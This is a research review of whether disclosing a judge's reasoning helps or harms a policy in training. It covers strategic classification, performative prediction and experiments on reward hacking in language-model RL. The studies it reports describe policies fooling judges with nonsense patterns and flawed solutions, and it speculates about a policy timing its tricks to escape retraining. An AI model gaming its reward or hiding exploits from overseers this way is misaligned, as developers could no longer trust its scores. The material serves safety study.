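In other ways a comment can reveal more than a gradient. A complicated model's gradient is only valid near the answer it was computed for, while a comment such as "every claim needs a source" applies to any answer. A comment also narrows down which of a text's many features affect its score. If 1,000 features were equally plausible and only one mattered, a comment that named it would supply about 10 bits of information, while a right-or-wrong verdict would supply at most one.

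How much an explanation gives away depends on what the model can already guess. Xie, Rauch and Zhang (2025), in *How Strategic Agents Respond*, simulated 1,000 people in each of five settings, including hiring and loan applications. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 advised each person on how to divide their effort between features such as education and income, without seeing the decision rule. In most settings, the advice raised both scores and true qualifications about as much as theory predicts for people who know the rule. The features had familiar names, so general knowledge was enough to guess which ones mattered. A language model graded on essays is in a similar position, so it probably learns little from a comment that its essay needs clearer structure. It would learn more from a comment that exposed a quirk of the judge.

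Withholding explanations doesn't always keep them from an attacker either. Oksuz and colleagues describe attacks on services that return only predictions. The attacker trains a substitute model and computes explanations from it, which provides some of the advantage that real explanations would give.

### When knowing the rule produces real work

In the model of Hardt and colleagues, agents can change how they look but not how good they are, so knowing the rule can only help them game it. In Kleinberg and Raghavan's *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?* (2018), agents can also improve. Each agent divides a fixed amount of effort between activities. The evaluator sees only the resulting features, such as exam marks, and must choose a rule that makes the agent prefer the useful activity.

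Suppose a student has ten hours to prepare for a test. Each hour of studying adds 2 points to the mark, and each hour of preparing to cheat adds 3. If the grade depends only on the test, no rule that rewards higher marks will make the student study, because the student can get the same mark by cheating in two thirds of the time.

Kleinberg and Raghavan's own example adds homework. Studying now adds 2 points an hour to both marks. Cheating still adds 3 to the test mark alone, and copying answers adds 3 to the homework mark alone. If the grade is a weighted average of the two marks, ten hours of each activity earn the following:

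| Weight on the test | Studying | Cheating on the test | Copying homework |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 20 | 30 | 0 |
| 80% | 20 | 24 | 6 |
| 50% | 20 | 15 | 15 |

Studying is the best choice whenever the test's weight is between one third and two thirds, because it raises both marks at once, even though there are faster ways to raise either one alone.

Kleinberg and Raghavan's general result depends on whether the agent can score just as well by replacing the desired effort with a smaller amount of other effort. An hour of studying adds 2 points to each mark. Gaining the same points dishonestly takes 40 minutes of cheating and 40 minutes of copying. Because that adds up to more than an hour, some set of weights makes studying the best choice. If cheating and copying each added 5 points an hour, gaining those points would take 48 minutes in total, and no set of weights would work. A more complicated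 rule that rewards higher marks wouldn't work either, since Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that whenever such a rule can induce the desired effort, a weighted sum can too.

The result requires the evaluator to know how each kind of effort affects the features, and the agent to know the rule. *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (2025) relaxes the second condition by letting agents be unsure of both the rule and how the features affect one another, but its guidance on designing rules for such agents comes from numerical experiments.

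The classroom example suggests that publishing the rule helps when the weights are equal, because a student who wrongly believed that the test counted for 80% would cheat. It also suggests that a partial explanation can do harm even when it is true. A student told only "you lost marks on the test" may act as if only the test counted, and cheating is the best strategy under that assumption. A judge's comment that mentions one fault and omits the rest of the rubric could have the same effect on a policy.

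### Telling improvement from gaming

Studying clearly makes a student better and cheating doesn't, but other cases are harder to judge. *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* (Miller, Milli and Hardt, 2019) shows that deciding them requires knowing what causes what. In its example, a company selects programmers partly by their contributions to open-source software. Good programmers contribute more, but the company's records could look the same under two different explanations. Contributing might make people better programmers, in which case applicants who respond to the rule improve. Or being a good programmer might lead people to contribute, in which case extra contributions only make applicants look better.

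Miller and colleagues define the improvement a rule causes as the change in agents' average true quality after they respond to it. If the change is positive, the rule encourages improvement, and otherwise it encourages gaming. Because this is an average, a rule can count as encouraging improvement even if many agents game it.

They then prove that designing a rule that encourages improvement is at least as hard as working out what causes what. The proof supposes a procedure that finds such a rule whenever one exists and otherwise reports failure. To learn whether A causes B or B causes A, one can run the procedure on a case where B is the quality to be improved and agents can change only A. The procedure will find a rule if A causes B, because changing A can then raise B, and will fail if B causes A, because changing A then has no effect on B. Repeating this for every linked pair reveals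 the direction of every link, which generally can't be determined from observational data. The proof assumes that wherever a causal link exists, some change to the cause improves the effect.

Solving the design problem is still possible, because experiments can reveal causes. *Causal Strategic Classification* (2023) describes later work that learns causes by varying the rule over time or by using a series of published rules as natural experiments, though both approaches predict a number instead of sorting people into groups. A developer can run controlled experiments more easily than a lender, who can't give 500 borrowers a second credit card and hold the rest of their lives constant. The developer can add headings to 500 answers, change nothing else, and see whether the gold score rises.

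It would be tempting to conclude that an overseer should reward only features that cause quality. But Miller and colleagues show that this is too simple. In one of their examples, quality depends on a cause X, and a symptom Z depends on quality. X could be how much a student knows, and Z an exam mark. The rule rewards only the symptom. Let a be the change that an agent makes to X and b the change to Z, and suppose the cost is

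½ (1.25a² − 1.5ab + 1.25b²)

The middle term makes it easier to raise both together than to raise the mark alone. An agent who maximises b minus this cost raises X by 0.75 and Z by 1.25, so true quality rises by 0.75. If the cost is ½(a² + b²) instead, the agent raises Z by 1 and leaves X alone, so quality stays the same. If the middle term is +1.5ab, perhaps because time spent faking marks reduces the time for learning, the agent lets X fall by 0.75. The rule is the same in all three cases, so only the relative costs determine whether it produces improvement, gaming or decline.

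### Choosing what to explain

An overseer can usually choose which of several true reasons to give. *Decisions, Counterfactual Explanations and Strategic Behavior* (Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2020) studies this choice for a lender that tells each rejected applicant one set of features that would guarantee a loan. The applicant changes to match those features if the loan is worth more than the effort.

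A lender does better to suggest the change that makes an applicant most likely to repay, provided she would make it, than to suggest the easiest change, which is the usual advice. Suppose a loan is worth 1 to an applicant. One change costs her 0.3 and would give her a 60% chance of repaying, and another costs 0.8 and would give her an 80% chance. She would make either change if it were the only one she knew about, so a lender that breaks even at 50% should tell her only about the second. The lender can issue only a limited number of different explanations, because an outsider who saw enough of them could reconstruct its decision rule. Finding the best set is computationally intractable in general (NP-hard), but adding explanations one at a time, each time choosing the one that helps the lender most, achieves at least 63% of the best possible result.

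In simulations on loan and credit-card data, explanations chosen this way earned the lender more than giving no explanation or explaining the easiest change. Changing the decision rule as well earned still more, especially when features were easy to change. On the credit-card data, better explanations of the old rule left most people no more likely to repay, but a large share of them improved when the lender also redesigned the rule. So how well explanations work can depend heavily on whether the designer wrote the rule with explanation in mind.

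Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez suggest that such results may persuade decision makers to be more open. However, they assume that the chance of repayment for a given set of features stays the same after people change their features in response to an explanation. Under this assumption, someone who meets a target by moving debt to a relative's account is as likely to repay as someone who paid the debt off. The model therefore excludes gaming, as they acknowledge. They show how to choose among explanations when every way of following them is honest, but not how often that is the case.

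In *Algorithmic Transparency with Strategic Users*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2023) allow for gaming and still find a broad set of conditions under which a firm gains by making its algorithm transparent. They separate causal features, which make a user more valuable to the firm, from correlational ones, which only predict value. The firm gains when transparency moves users' effort to the causal features.

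A simplified example shows how that can happen. Suppose half of a firm's applicants are able and would each produce 10, and the firm secretly uses a correlational feature that identifies them perfectly. A training course would raise their output to 13, but they have no reason to take it because they get hired anyway. If the firm publishes its rule, everyone acquires the feature at almost no cost, and it no longer identifies the able applicants. They now need another way to stand out. If a job is worth 5 and the course costs 2 for them and 6 for everyone else, only they will take it. The firm hires the same people as before, and each now produces 13 but is 2 worse off. Wang and colleagues likewise find that users don't always benefit from transparency.

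In this example, the firm gains by publishing only if the course teaches something. If the course cost the other applicants 4, they would take it too, and the firm could no longer tell the groups apart. The firm also changes its rule once the old feature stops working, so the example compares two different rules and doesn't show that publishing the old one was harmless. A firm that could commit in advance to requiring the course would get the same gain without revealing the secret feature.

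*Bayesian Strategic Classification* (Cohen, Sharifi-Malvajerdi and colleagues, 2024) studies what happens when a designer reveals only part of a rule. In one example, a technology company tells job applicants that the interview will cover lists and binary trees, two basic ways of organising data. Applicants can study these topics but can't memorise answers to questions they haven't seen. The paper proves that such true but incomplete disclosure can lead to more accurate decisions than full disclosure, even when the designer has picked the best rule for full disclosure. A judge's written reasons are similarly incomplete, although usually nobody has chosen what to leave out.

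### The cheapest-way test

These results suggest a test for whether to show a policy a given reason. Disclosing the reason helps if doing the task well is the easiest way to satisfy the judge on that point, and harms if there is an easier way. The answer therefore depends on what the judge can detect as well as on what the comment says. Kleinberg and Raghavan's swap follows the same logic, and the example with X and Z shows why the test compares effort rather than checking whether the criterion itself causes quality.

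During training, a policy most easily learns responses that it already produces fairly often. If it almost never produces a response that would satisfy a comment, the comment has little effect.

Suppose a judge reads a mathematical proof and comments that the third step assumes, without proof, that a sequence converges. The policy could prove convergence, write "it is easy to see that the sequence converges", or add a paragraph that only looks like a proof. If the judge passes the answer to a program that checks every inference, the last two responses fail, and the easiest way to satisfy the comment is to write a correct proof, whether of that step or by another route. The comment is then safe to disclose, and the policy can use it to find exactly where the proof needs work. But if the judge is a language model that mostly checks whether some justification is present, any policy that finds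 the real proof hard can satisfy the judge more easily with the fake paragraph. And if the sequence doesn't converge, the step can't be proved, so a policy that keeps the step can satisfy the judge only by faking a proof.

A comment that an answer is poorly organised could lead the policy to rework the argument so that each part prepares for the next, or to leave the argument as it is and add headings, a numbered list and an opening summary. The second option is almost certainly easier, because language models produce headings and lists very readily, and a judge that associates these with good organisation will raise its score. Some readers may find the headings useful, so the gold score could rise a little too. If the developer adds headings to otherwise unchanged answers and the judge's score rises by much more than the gold score, that would indicate gaming.

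A more specific comment could change the result. If the judge writes that the second paragraph uses a term that the answer doesn't define until the fifth, adding headings won't help. The easiest fix is to move the definition, which is a real improvement. This comment reveals more about the judge's standards than "poorly organised" does, but it gives the policy less opportunity to game them. The vague comment lets the policy make whatever easy change the judge will accept as organisation. So the amount that a reason discloses is a poor guide to the harm it does.

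## When the overseer is retrained on what it caused: performative prediction

The cheapest-way test treats the overseer as fixed, but developers often retrain their overseers. If a policy learns to get higher scores from a reward model by adding headings, the developer can have people label some of the new answers and retrain the reward model on those labels. The policy then adapts to the retrained reward model, and its answers change again.

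*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives a general theory of such loops. A prediction is performative when it influences the outcome it predicts. For example, a bank that expects an applicant to default may charge a high interest rate, which makes default more likely.

### Stable models and optimal models

Let θ stand for a model's parameters, the numbers that training sets. Ordinary machine learning assumes that data come from one fixed distribution. Here, deploying the model changes the distribution to D(θ). The model's performative risk is its average loss on the data that it brings about:

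PR(θ) = average of ℓ(z; θ) over data points z drawn from D(θ)

A model is performatively optimal if no other model has lower performative risk. A model is performatively stable if no other model would have lower loss on the data that this model produces. A developer who retrains a stable model on fresh data gets the same model back.

To find the optimal model, a developer would have to compare each candidate on the data that candidate would produce. Retraining compares all candidates on the data the current model produced, so it can lead to a model that is stable but not optimal.

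Suppose that when a model predicts θ, the outcome is 1 + εθ on average. With squared loss, the best prediction for any set of data is its average, so each round of retraining replaces θ with 1 + εθ. Starting from 0, the predictions run as follows:

| Round | ε = 0.5 | ε = 1.2 | ε = −1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 2.2 | −0.2 |
| 3 | 1.75 | 3.64 | 1.24 |
| 4 | 1.88 | 5.37 | −0.49 |

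A positive ε means the prediction partly fulfils itself. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) gives the example of a video platform that displays a video more prominently when it predicts a long watch time. A negative ε means the prediction moves the outcome away from what was predicted, as when a traffic forecast sends drivers onto the recommended road until that road jams.

With ε = 0.5, the predictions approach 2, which is stable because 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 2. With ε = 1.2, retraining moves the predictions away from the stable point at −5, and they grow without limit. With ε = −1.2, the predictions swing more and more widely around a stable point at about 0.45.

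If the spread of outcomes doesn't depend on θ, the stable point in each column is also optimal. The prediction there equals the average outcome, and no choice of θ can reduce the remaining loss.

Perdomo and colleagues give an example in which the stable and optimal models differ. A feature X is either +1 or −1, and the model predicts that a coin will land heads with probability ½ + θX. The true probability is ½ + μX + εθX. The stable θ is μ/(1 − ε), while the optimal θ is μ/(1 − 2ε). Suppose μ and ε are both 0.2. When X is +1, the stable model predicts a 75% chance of heads, which is the true probability. The optimal model predicts 83%, although the true probability is then only 77%. Its average squared loss is still slightly lower (0.183 versus 0.188) because its more extreme prediction makes the coin more lopsided and therefore easier to predict.

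When the theory is applied to an overseer, performative risk measures the overseer's own error. A reward model could therefore achieve a low error by steering the policy towards answers that are easy to score, whether or not they are good.

Strategic classification is a special case, in which D(θ) is the population after all agents have made their best responses. In the earlier threshold example, the published threshold of 0.7 is performatively optimal, but retraining may not reach it. Suppose the designer starts at 0.5 and raises the threshold in small steps whenever doing so would reduce errors on the current data. At 0.5, nearly everyone who scores exactly 0.5 is an unqualified agent who has inflated, so the designer raises the threshold. The designer keeps raising it until 0.6, where half of the agents who have inflated to the threshold are qualified. Raising it further would no longer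 reduce errors on the current data, so the designer stops there and misjudges 10% of all agents. A threshold of 0.7 would misjudge nobody once agents had responded to it, but on the current data it appears to reject many qualified agents.

### When retraining settles

Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a single stable point if ε < γ/β. The three constants are:

- ε, the sensitivity, limits how far the data move when the model changes. If the parameters of two models are a distance d apart, their data distributions are at most εd apart. The measure is the earth mover's distance, the least average distance that data points must travel to turn one distribution into the other.
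- γ, the strong convexity, is the minimum curvature of the loss as θ changes. When γ is high, the loss rises steeply on either side of the best θ, so a shift in the data moves the best θ only a little.
- β, the joint smoothness, limits how quickly the slope of the loss changes when θ or the data change.

Each round multiplies the distance to the stable point by at most εβ/γ. For the squared loss in the table, β and γ are equal, so the condition is that the absolute value of ε is less than 1. With ε = 0.5, the distance halves every round. With ε = 0.9, the stable point is 10, and retraining takes 44 rounds to get within 0.1 of it.

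Retraining may never settle if any of the conditions fails. If they all hold and the loss doesn't change too quickly with the data, every stable point is close to every optimal one, and they are closer when the feedback is weaker. Perdomo and colleagues simulated a lender retraining its model on data from 18,357 people who could manipulate three of their ten features. Retraining settled within a few rounds when sensitivity was low, including at some values above the theorem's limit, and failed to settle when it was high.

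Large neural networks don't meet the theorem's conditions. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (Mofakhami, Mitliagkas and Gidel, 2023) points out that the networks' loss is not strongly convex in the parameters. The loss is usually strongly convex in the predictions, and the paper uses this to prove convergence, but the proof needs a stricter assumption about the data. Similar predictions must lead to similar data under a measure that divides the squared change in each outcome's probability by its earlier probability. If a policy goes from using a trick in one answer in a million to using it in half of them, that change alone adds about 250,000 to the measure. Reinforcement learning can produce such jumps after a small change in the reward, so the assumption is doubtful for a policy in training.

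Better algorithms may not help much when feedback is strong. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) proves that just above the theorem's limit, finding even an approximately stable point can be as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium, for which no efficient general method is known. This holds even with the table's squared loss and linear response, once the model has many parameters instead of one. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) avoids the usual conditions by accepting a random mixture of models, where no single model does better on the data the mixture produces. But finding the mixture takes many deployments, and *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026) tries to reduce that number. For a reward model, each deployment could mean another training run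 for the policy.

Another option is regularisation, which raises γ by penalising large values. Anagnostides and colleagues warn that it can eliminate the meaningful stable points. But according to Hardt, if part of the outcome doesn't depend on the model, such as a video's quality, regularised retraining can converge to a scaled copy of that part even when feedback is strong. For example, adding a penalty of θ² to the loss in the ε = 1.2 column makes the predictions converge to 1.25. A uniform change of scale would do no harm in GRPO, which rescales the scores in each group. But the scaling is uniform only if feedback is equally strong for every answer. If feedback is stronger for padded answers than for concise ones, the reward model could still rank them wrongly.

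### What this means for a refreshed reward model

Suppose a developer keeps retraining a reward model on a policy's newest outputs. Then θ is the reward model's parameters, and D(θ) is the distribution of answers that the policy gives after training against that reward model, together with people's labels. Gaming tends to make the feedback negative. If the reward model gives headings a high weight, the policy adds them everywhere, and they stop being a sign of a good answer. The next reward model then gives them a low weight, the policy stops adding them needlessly, and they become a sign of a good answer again.

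Disclosure plausibly raises the sensitivity, because a policy that has read the new criteria can respond immediately to a small change in them. If disclosure moved ε from −0.5 to −1.2, retraining would oscillate instead of settling, and each patch would set off another round of gaming. This is an inference from the theory. It is weaker if the policy can learn nearly as much from a long run of scores as from the criteria, because disclosure then mainly makes it respond sooner. It is also weaker if the criteria pass the cheapest-way test, because they then remain good signs of quality after the policy responds, which brings ε closer to zero.

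A developer could test the inference. Hardt shows that if the feedback is linear and constant, three successive models are enough to measure it. In the last column of the table, the first round changes θ by 1 and the second by −1.2, and the second change divided by the first is ε. The developer could run two rounds of retraining with the judge's comments disclosed and two without, then compare the ratios. *Statistical Inference under Performativity* (2026), which applies the framework to language models that help produce their own training data, treats estimating the sensitivity as a key step.

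In the table, the model changes the correct prediction. In reward modelling, the policy changes which stories turn up, but the quality of a given story doesn't depend on which reward model the developer uses. Hardt's analysis implies that this change in the stories alone wouldn't stop retraining from settling if the reward model had unlimited data, could fit every possible answer separately, and no answer ever became impossible. One refit would then be enough.

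Real reward models have limited labels and must extrapolate to answers that the policy hasn't yet written. *CoRe* (2026) refits a reward model on a video generator's current samples, and argues similarly that a fixed reward model gets no supervision in the regions that optimisation creates. So a refreshed reward model may fail to settle because the policy keeps finding unlabelled regions, even if the weights already corrected stay correct.

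### Experiments with refreshed reward models

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, retrained a reward model over four rounds. In each round, a 7-billion-parameter gold model labelled pairs of answers from the latest policy. A 70-million-parameter reward model learned from the labels, and a 410-million-parameter policy trained against it. The gap between the reward model's scores and the gold model's scores narrowed over the rounds. Most of the improvement came in the first three, and a small gap remained after the fourth.

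The best method trained each reward model on the labels from all rounds so far and restarted the policy from its original state each time. The table suggests one reason why pooling the labels might help. If each round with ε = −1.2 also uses the data from every earlier round, the predictions run 0, 1, 0.4, 0.44, 0.45 and settle near 0.45. Pooling wouldn't stop the growth when ε = 1.2. Wolf and colleagues attribute the benefit to the larger amount of training data. Restarting the policy also matters, because when they continued from the previous round's policy, it failed to recover from the overoptimisation of the second round.

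*Cooper* (2025) updates the reward model alongside the policy during training on mathematics. With a fixed reward model, accuracy on the MATH500 test fell from 58% to below 52% at around step 120, while the training reward rose almost to its maximum of 1. With the updated reward model, accuracy improved throughout and ended at 58%, and the training reward stayed around 0.5.

Refreshing the reward model worked less well in a clinical counselling experiment by Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), reported in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*. Training against their original reward model produced a policy that began about 60% of its replies with "Okay". A language model identified other habits that the reward model seemed to encourage, such as asking several questions at once. Baldo and colleagues built about 15,000 new pairs, each matching a reply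 without these habits with a reply that had at least one. They added these to the original 30,000 or so pairs and trained a new reward model and a new policy. As before, the policy's score on an outside benchmark rose and then fell while its reward kept rising, but the habits it exploited were mostly different. Accuracy on held-out preferences did not reveal the difference between the reward models, at 78.5% for the old one and 78.6% for the new one.

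The source of the labels may help explain why these results differ from those of Wolf and colleagues, who used a gold model to score new answers in every round. Baldo and colleagues chose the preferred replies using the old reward model's scores and the list of known habits. Their new pairs therefore taught the reward model about faults they had already found, but added no new judgements of quality. They updated the reward model only once, so their experiment doesn't show whether the process would have stabilised over further rounds.

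A theorem by Skalse and others, restated in *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026), suggests that patching will rarely remove every exploit. If the set of possible policies is rich enough, any two reward functions that each prefer some policies to others either rank all policies identically or put at least one pair in opposite orders. So unless a patched reward model ranks all policies correctly, it still ranks some worse policy above a better one. But the theorem doesn't imply that training will find such a pair, or that the difference in quality will be large.

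A reward model can also stop changing under retraining because its errors go undetected. Wang and colleagues warn that an evaluator and a policy that adapt to each other often converge on shared blind spots. If the judge that labels the new data has the same blind spot as the reward model, retraining won't correct it. The reward model is then performatively stable, but that isn't evidence that the gaming has stopped.

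None of these experiments varied what the policy knew about its reward model, so they don't show whether disclosure makes refreshing less effective.

### Who leads depends on speed

In most work on strategic classification, the designer moves first and the agents respond. In *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?*, Zrnic, Mazumdar and colleagues (2021) argue that the order depends on how quickly each side adapts. The slower side leads, because the faster side can finish responding before the slower one moves again.

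If a spam filter stays in place for months, spammers do best by tailoring their emails to it. But if the filter retrains every few hours and spammers change their emails only once a week, they do better to choose emails that will still get through after the filter has retrained on them. Ride-sharing drivers have used a similar strategy, logging off together until the pricing algorithm responded to the shortage by raising fares.

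Both sides can do better when the agents lead. In one of the paper's examples, a designer fits a linear regression, and agents shift their features to raise their predicted scores. Suppose the true coefficients have a combined size of 1 and agents can shift by up to 2. If the designer leads, the agents shift by the full 2 and gain 0.4, and the designer's loss is 0.4 above the unavoidable minimum. If the agents lead, they shift by only 1, because a larger shift would make the retrained model discount their features too heavily. They gain 0.5, and the designer's loss falls to 0.25 above the minimum. If agents can shift by no more than 1, it makes no difference who leads.

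A reward model that stays fixed throughout a training run reacts more slowly than the policy, which has the whole run to find its weaknesses. The updated reward model in *Cooper* reacts much sooner. So do the penalties that Baldo and colleagues revised during training, which worked better than refreshing the reward model between runs. But the agents in the regression example held back because they anticipated the designer's reaction, and a policy that acts only from habit would not do that. A reward-seeking policy that knew when its overseer would next be retrained might hold back, using a trick just rarely enough to keep it out of the new training data. Telling a policy about the retraining could therefore reduce gaming while making the remaining gaming harder to find.

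## What policies learn about an overseer from reward alone

The policies in the retraining experiments found flaws in their reward models without anyone describing those models to them. How often this happens is the baseline for judging disclosure, because gaming that would have happened just as soon without disclosure can't be attributed to it.

Disclosing an overseer's reasoning doesn't change which answers the overseer scores highest, as long as the overseer stays the same. *The Policy Cliff* (Xu, 2025) shows that gaming can be optimal when the reward leaves something out. If only the final answer counts, a policy that reaches it by a shortcut and then invents the reasoning scores as well as one that reasons honestly. Because the two tie, a tiny change in the reward can switch the best policy from one to the other. Disclosure can still change whether and how soon training reaches a policy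 that games the reward, because GRPO reinforces only answers that the policy produces.

### Which loophole a policy finds first

*Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) tested whether a developer can predict before training which loophole a policy will exploit first. The policy, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, answered maths problems. Its only reward was the verdict of a judge that compared its answer with the known solution. Most of the judges in the study were over 90% accurate on ordinary answers, but some also accepted nonsense. The study covers 14 patterns of nonsense answers, including a lone opening curly bracket, the words "Thought process:" with nothing after them, and a bare claim that the answer is correct.

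Lyu and colleagues predict that the policy will first exploit the pattern with the highest exposure:

exposure = answers per step × how often the policy produces the pattern × how often the judge wrongly accepts it

This is how many times per training step the pattern earns a reward at the start. Before training, we can measure how often the policy produces the pattern by sampling its answers, and how often the judge rewards the pattern by showing it to the judge.

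The policy almost never produced these patterns by itself. Before any training, only 19 of 174,760 sampled answers contained one. At 256 answers per step, fewer than 0.03 answers with a pattern would be rewarded per step, even if the judge accepted them all. Three runs started from this untrained policy and used the most easily fooled judge, and no pattern took hold in 300 steps. For the other runs, Lyu and colleagues replaced some of the policy's own correct answers with the patterns, then fine-tuned the policy on the resulting set. Each pattern made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4% of the examples, and the proportions varied between runs.

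The main experiment had 36 runs with seven judges, and the policy exploited at least one pattern in 12 of the runs. In all 12, it first exploited the pattern with the highest exposure. Predictions of the first exploited pattern based on the judge's false-positive rate alone would have been correct in only 6 of the 12 runs, and predictions based on the policy's frequency alone in 2.

One of six further runs shows why both numbers matter. The starting policy produced the lone bracket in 2.5% of its answers and "Thought process:" in 0.7%. The judge accepted the bracket 69% of the time and "Thought process:" 86% of the time. The exposures were 4.3 and 1.5, and the policy exploited the bracket first, at step 40. "Thought process:" began to spread at step 50 and had replaced the bracket by the end of the run. Once most answers in a group use the bracket, the group's average score approaches 69%,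 so an answer that passes 86% of the time has an advantage. Exposure predicts which pattern the policy exploits first, but the policy can later move to the pattern the judge accepts most often, provided that it still produces that pattern.

In two runs, Lyu and colleagues repeated the training with a rule that rejected the pattern the policy had exploited first. The rule delayed exploitation by only 10 or 20 steps, because the policy exploited a different pattern instead.

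All the exploitation in the main experiment happened on hard problems, which the original policy had solved once or twice in eight attempts. On easy problems, which it had solved five to seven times, even patterns with exposures of up to 9.4 never took hold. GRPO's normalisation explains much of this. If the judge accepts a share q of a group of eight answers, each accepted answer has an advantage of

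√(7(1 − q) / 8q)

The more easily fooled judges accepted around 20% of answers to hard problems and around 64% of answers to easy ones, which gives an accepted answer an advantage of about 1.9 on hard problems and about 0.7 on easy ones. Each accepted exploit therefore counted roughly 2.6 times as much on hard problems. An exploit also had to be accepted more often than the average answer to gain anything. A pattern that the judge accepts 60% of the time gains when the average is 20%, but not when it is 64%. The hard and easy problems came from different sources, so difficulty may not be the whole explanation.

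### What naming a loophole could add

We can use the exposure formula to estimate the effect an explanation could have. Suppose a policy produces a pattern in 0.5% of its answers and the judge wrongly accepts it 60% of the time. With 256 answers per step, the policy is rewarded for the pattern an average of 256 × 0.005 × 0.6 ≈ 0.77 times per step. If a comment from the judge led the policy to use the pattern in 1.5% of its answers, that average would rise to 2.3.

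In the main experiment, no pattern with an exposure below 1.92 took hold. The first exploitation came at a step number roughly equal to 280 divided by the exposure. By that rule, the policy in the example would start exploiting the pattern around step 360 without the comment, after a 300-step run had ended. With the comment, it would start around step 120 and game the overseer for more than half the run.

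However, Lyu and colleagues made the patterns more frequent through fine-tuning, not disclosure. A comment in the prompt may have a shorter-lived effect, or the policy may read about a loophole and not use it. The study shows what happens once a pattern becomes more frequent, but not how much a comment would increase its frequency.

A comment could also reduce gaming by helping the policy solve hard problems. The judge would then accept more honest answers, so each accepted exploit would gain less advantage. Raising the acceptance rate from 20% to 64% would cut that advantage by a factor of about 2.6. A comment that passes the cheapest-way test should have this effect, since it makes honest success more common without increasing use of the loophole.

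*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) gives a rough idea of how much difference a description could make. The researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter policy on a score from an ordinary rubric-based judge, plus a bonus of 0.5 whenever a second judge detected a chosen feature. They did not tell the policy about the bonus. The four features were particular words, a particular format, phrases of blessing, and self-praise. They tested each feature on two sets of tasks, for eight runs in total.

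In six of the eight runs, the policy began to exploit the bonus between step 68 and step 478. It tended to take longer to find features that were associated with poor answers early in training. On instruction-following tasks, for example, the odds that an answer contained self-praise were about half as high for successful answers as for unsuccessful ones, and the policy didn't exploit self-praise until step 478. In the other two runs, the policy never found the bonus, and the researchers suspect this was because it rarely produced the feature.

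They also asked the original model to produce each feature. It produced the required format in 66% of attempts, self-praise in 95%, blessings in 99% and the particular words in 100%. So the policy needed hundreds of training steps to find some features that the original model could already produce on request. One of the two bonuses the policy never found was for blessings in the instruction-following tasks.

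These percentages probably overstate the effect of a single comment, because an instruction to praise oneself is much more direct than a judge's remark that an answer sounded unsure of itself. But they show that the policy could have used most of these features if it had tried them. Its failure to try them protected a secret overseer, and a revealing comment would remove that protection.

### How quickly policies fool their judges

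If a policy's ordinary mistakes already fool the judge, the policy doesn't need to find a strange pattern. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained policies with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters on school maths problems. The judges saw the problem and the policy's solution but not the correct answer. The reward depended on how strongly they favoured "Yes" over "No" when asked whether the solution was correct. The table gives results for the smaller policy and three judges from the Qwen2.5 family. That policy solved 33% of the test problems before this training.

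| Judge's parameters | Wrong answers accepted before training | Wrong answers accepted, steps 101–150 | Step when rejections had fallen by 30% | Policy's accuracy at step 150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 45% | 99% | 14 | 9% |
| 3 billion | 27% | 86% | 17 | 25% |
| 7 billion | 16% | 47% | 49 | 33% |

The fourth column gives the step by which the judge's rate of rejecting wrong answers had fallen by 30%. With 64 answers per step, the smallest judge reached this point after about 900 answers.

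Most of the wrong answers that fooled the judges were fluent solutions with a mistake in them. In one, the policy correctly found that three children had drawn 5, 8 and 28 pictures, but added these up to 31 instead of 41, and the 7-billion-parameter judge accepted the result. In a sample of 220 accepted wrong answers, 127 set the problem up wrongly and 54 contained an arithmetic slip. No answers used odd strings of characters to trick the judges. The accepted wrong answers were usually shorter than the rejected ones.

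The idea behind exposure may explain why these judges failed so much faster than those of Lyu and colleagues. Early in training, about 78% of the smaller policy's answers were wrong, and the smallest judge initially accepted 45% of wrong answers. The judge therefore accepted around 22 mistakes per step, compared with less than 0.03 for Lyu and colleagues' patterns before they fine-tuned the policy. Keeping the judge's reasoning secret would do little to delay gaming that starts this fast.

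In Wang's study, the policy's average accuracy rose by no more than 4 percentage points in any of the 12 pairs of judge and policy. The judges limited the larger policy's gains, since its accuracy rose by about 5 points when the same training used the correct answers as the reward. The smaller policy made no clear gain with either reward.

Training against a flawed judge can still help at first. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a larger policy, of the same class as Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, on harder maths problems, with the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a fixed judge. In their baseline runs, the policy's accuracy peaked at about 73%, close to the 77% it reached when it was rewarded for correct answers. Accuracy then fell while the judge's reward kept rising. A developer without the correct answers would have no direct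 way to tell when to stop training.

Kenton and colleagues write that reward hacking gets worse when the judge is weaker than the policy, and they found that weakening the judge further made the hacking start sooner. But weakening a judge both makes it worse at judging and widens the gap between it and the policy. Wang tried to separate these effects by comparing pairs of policies and judges. The 0.5-billion-parameter policy fooled a judge six times its size by step 17, while the 1.5-billion-parameter policy took until step 45 to fool a judge five times its size. If the relative gap between judge and policy were what mattered, the first judge should have lasted at least as long as the second, since it was larger relative to its policy.

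Judges that were better at telling right answers from wrong ones before training were fooled less by the end (correlation −0.69 over the 12 pairs, 95% interval −0.94 to −0.14). Size alone did not reliably predict this across model families. Among judges with 7 or 8 billion parameters, the rejection rate for wrong answers had fallen by 37% for Qwen, 67% for Llama and 85% for OLMo by the end of training. Twelve pairs are too few to rule out an effect of the gap, and the only judge Wang tested that was smaller than its policy solved the problems about as well as the policy did.

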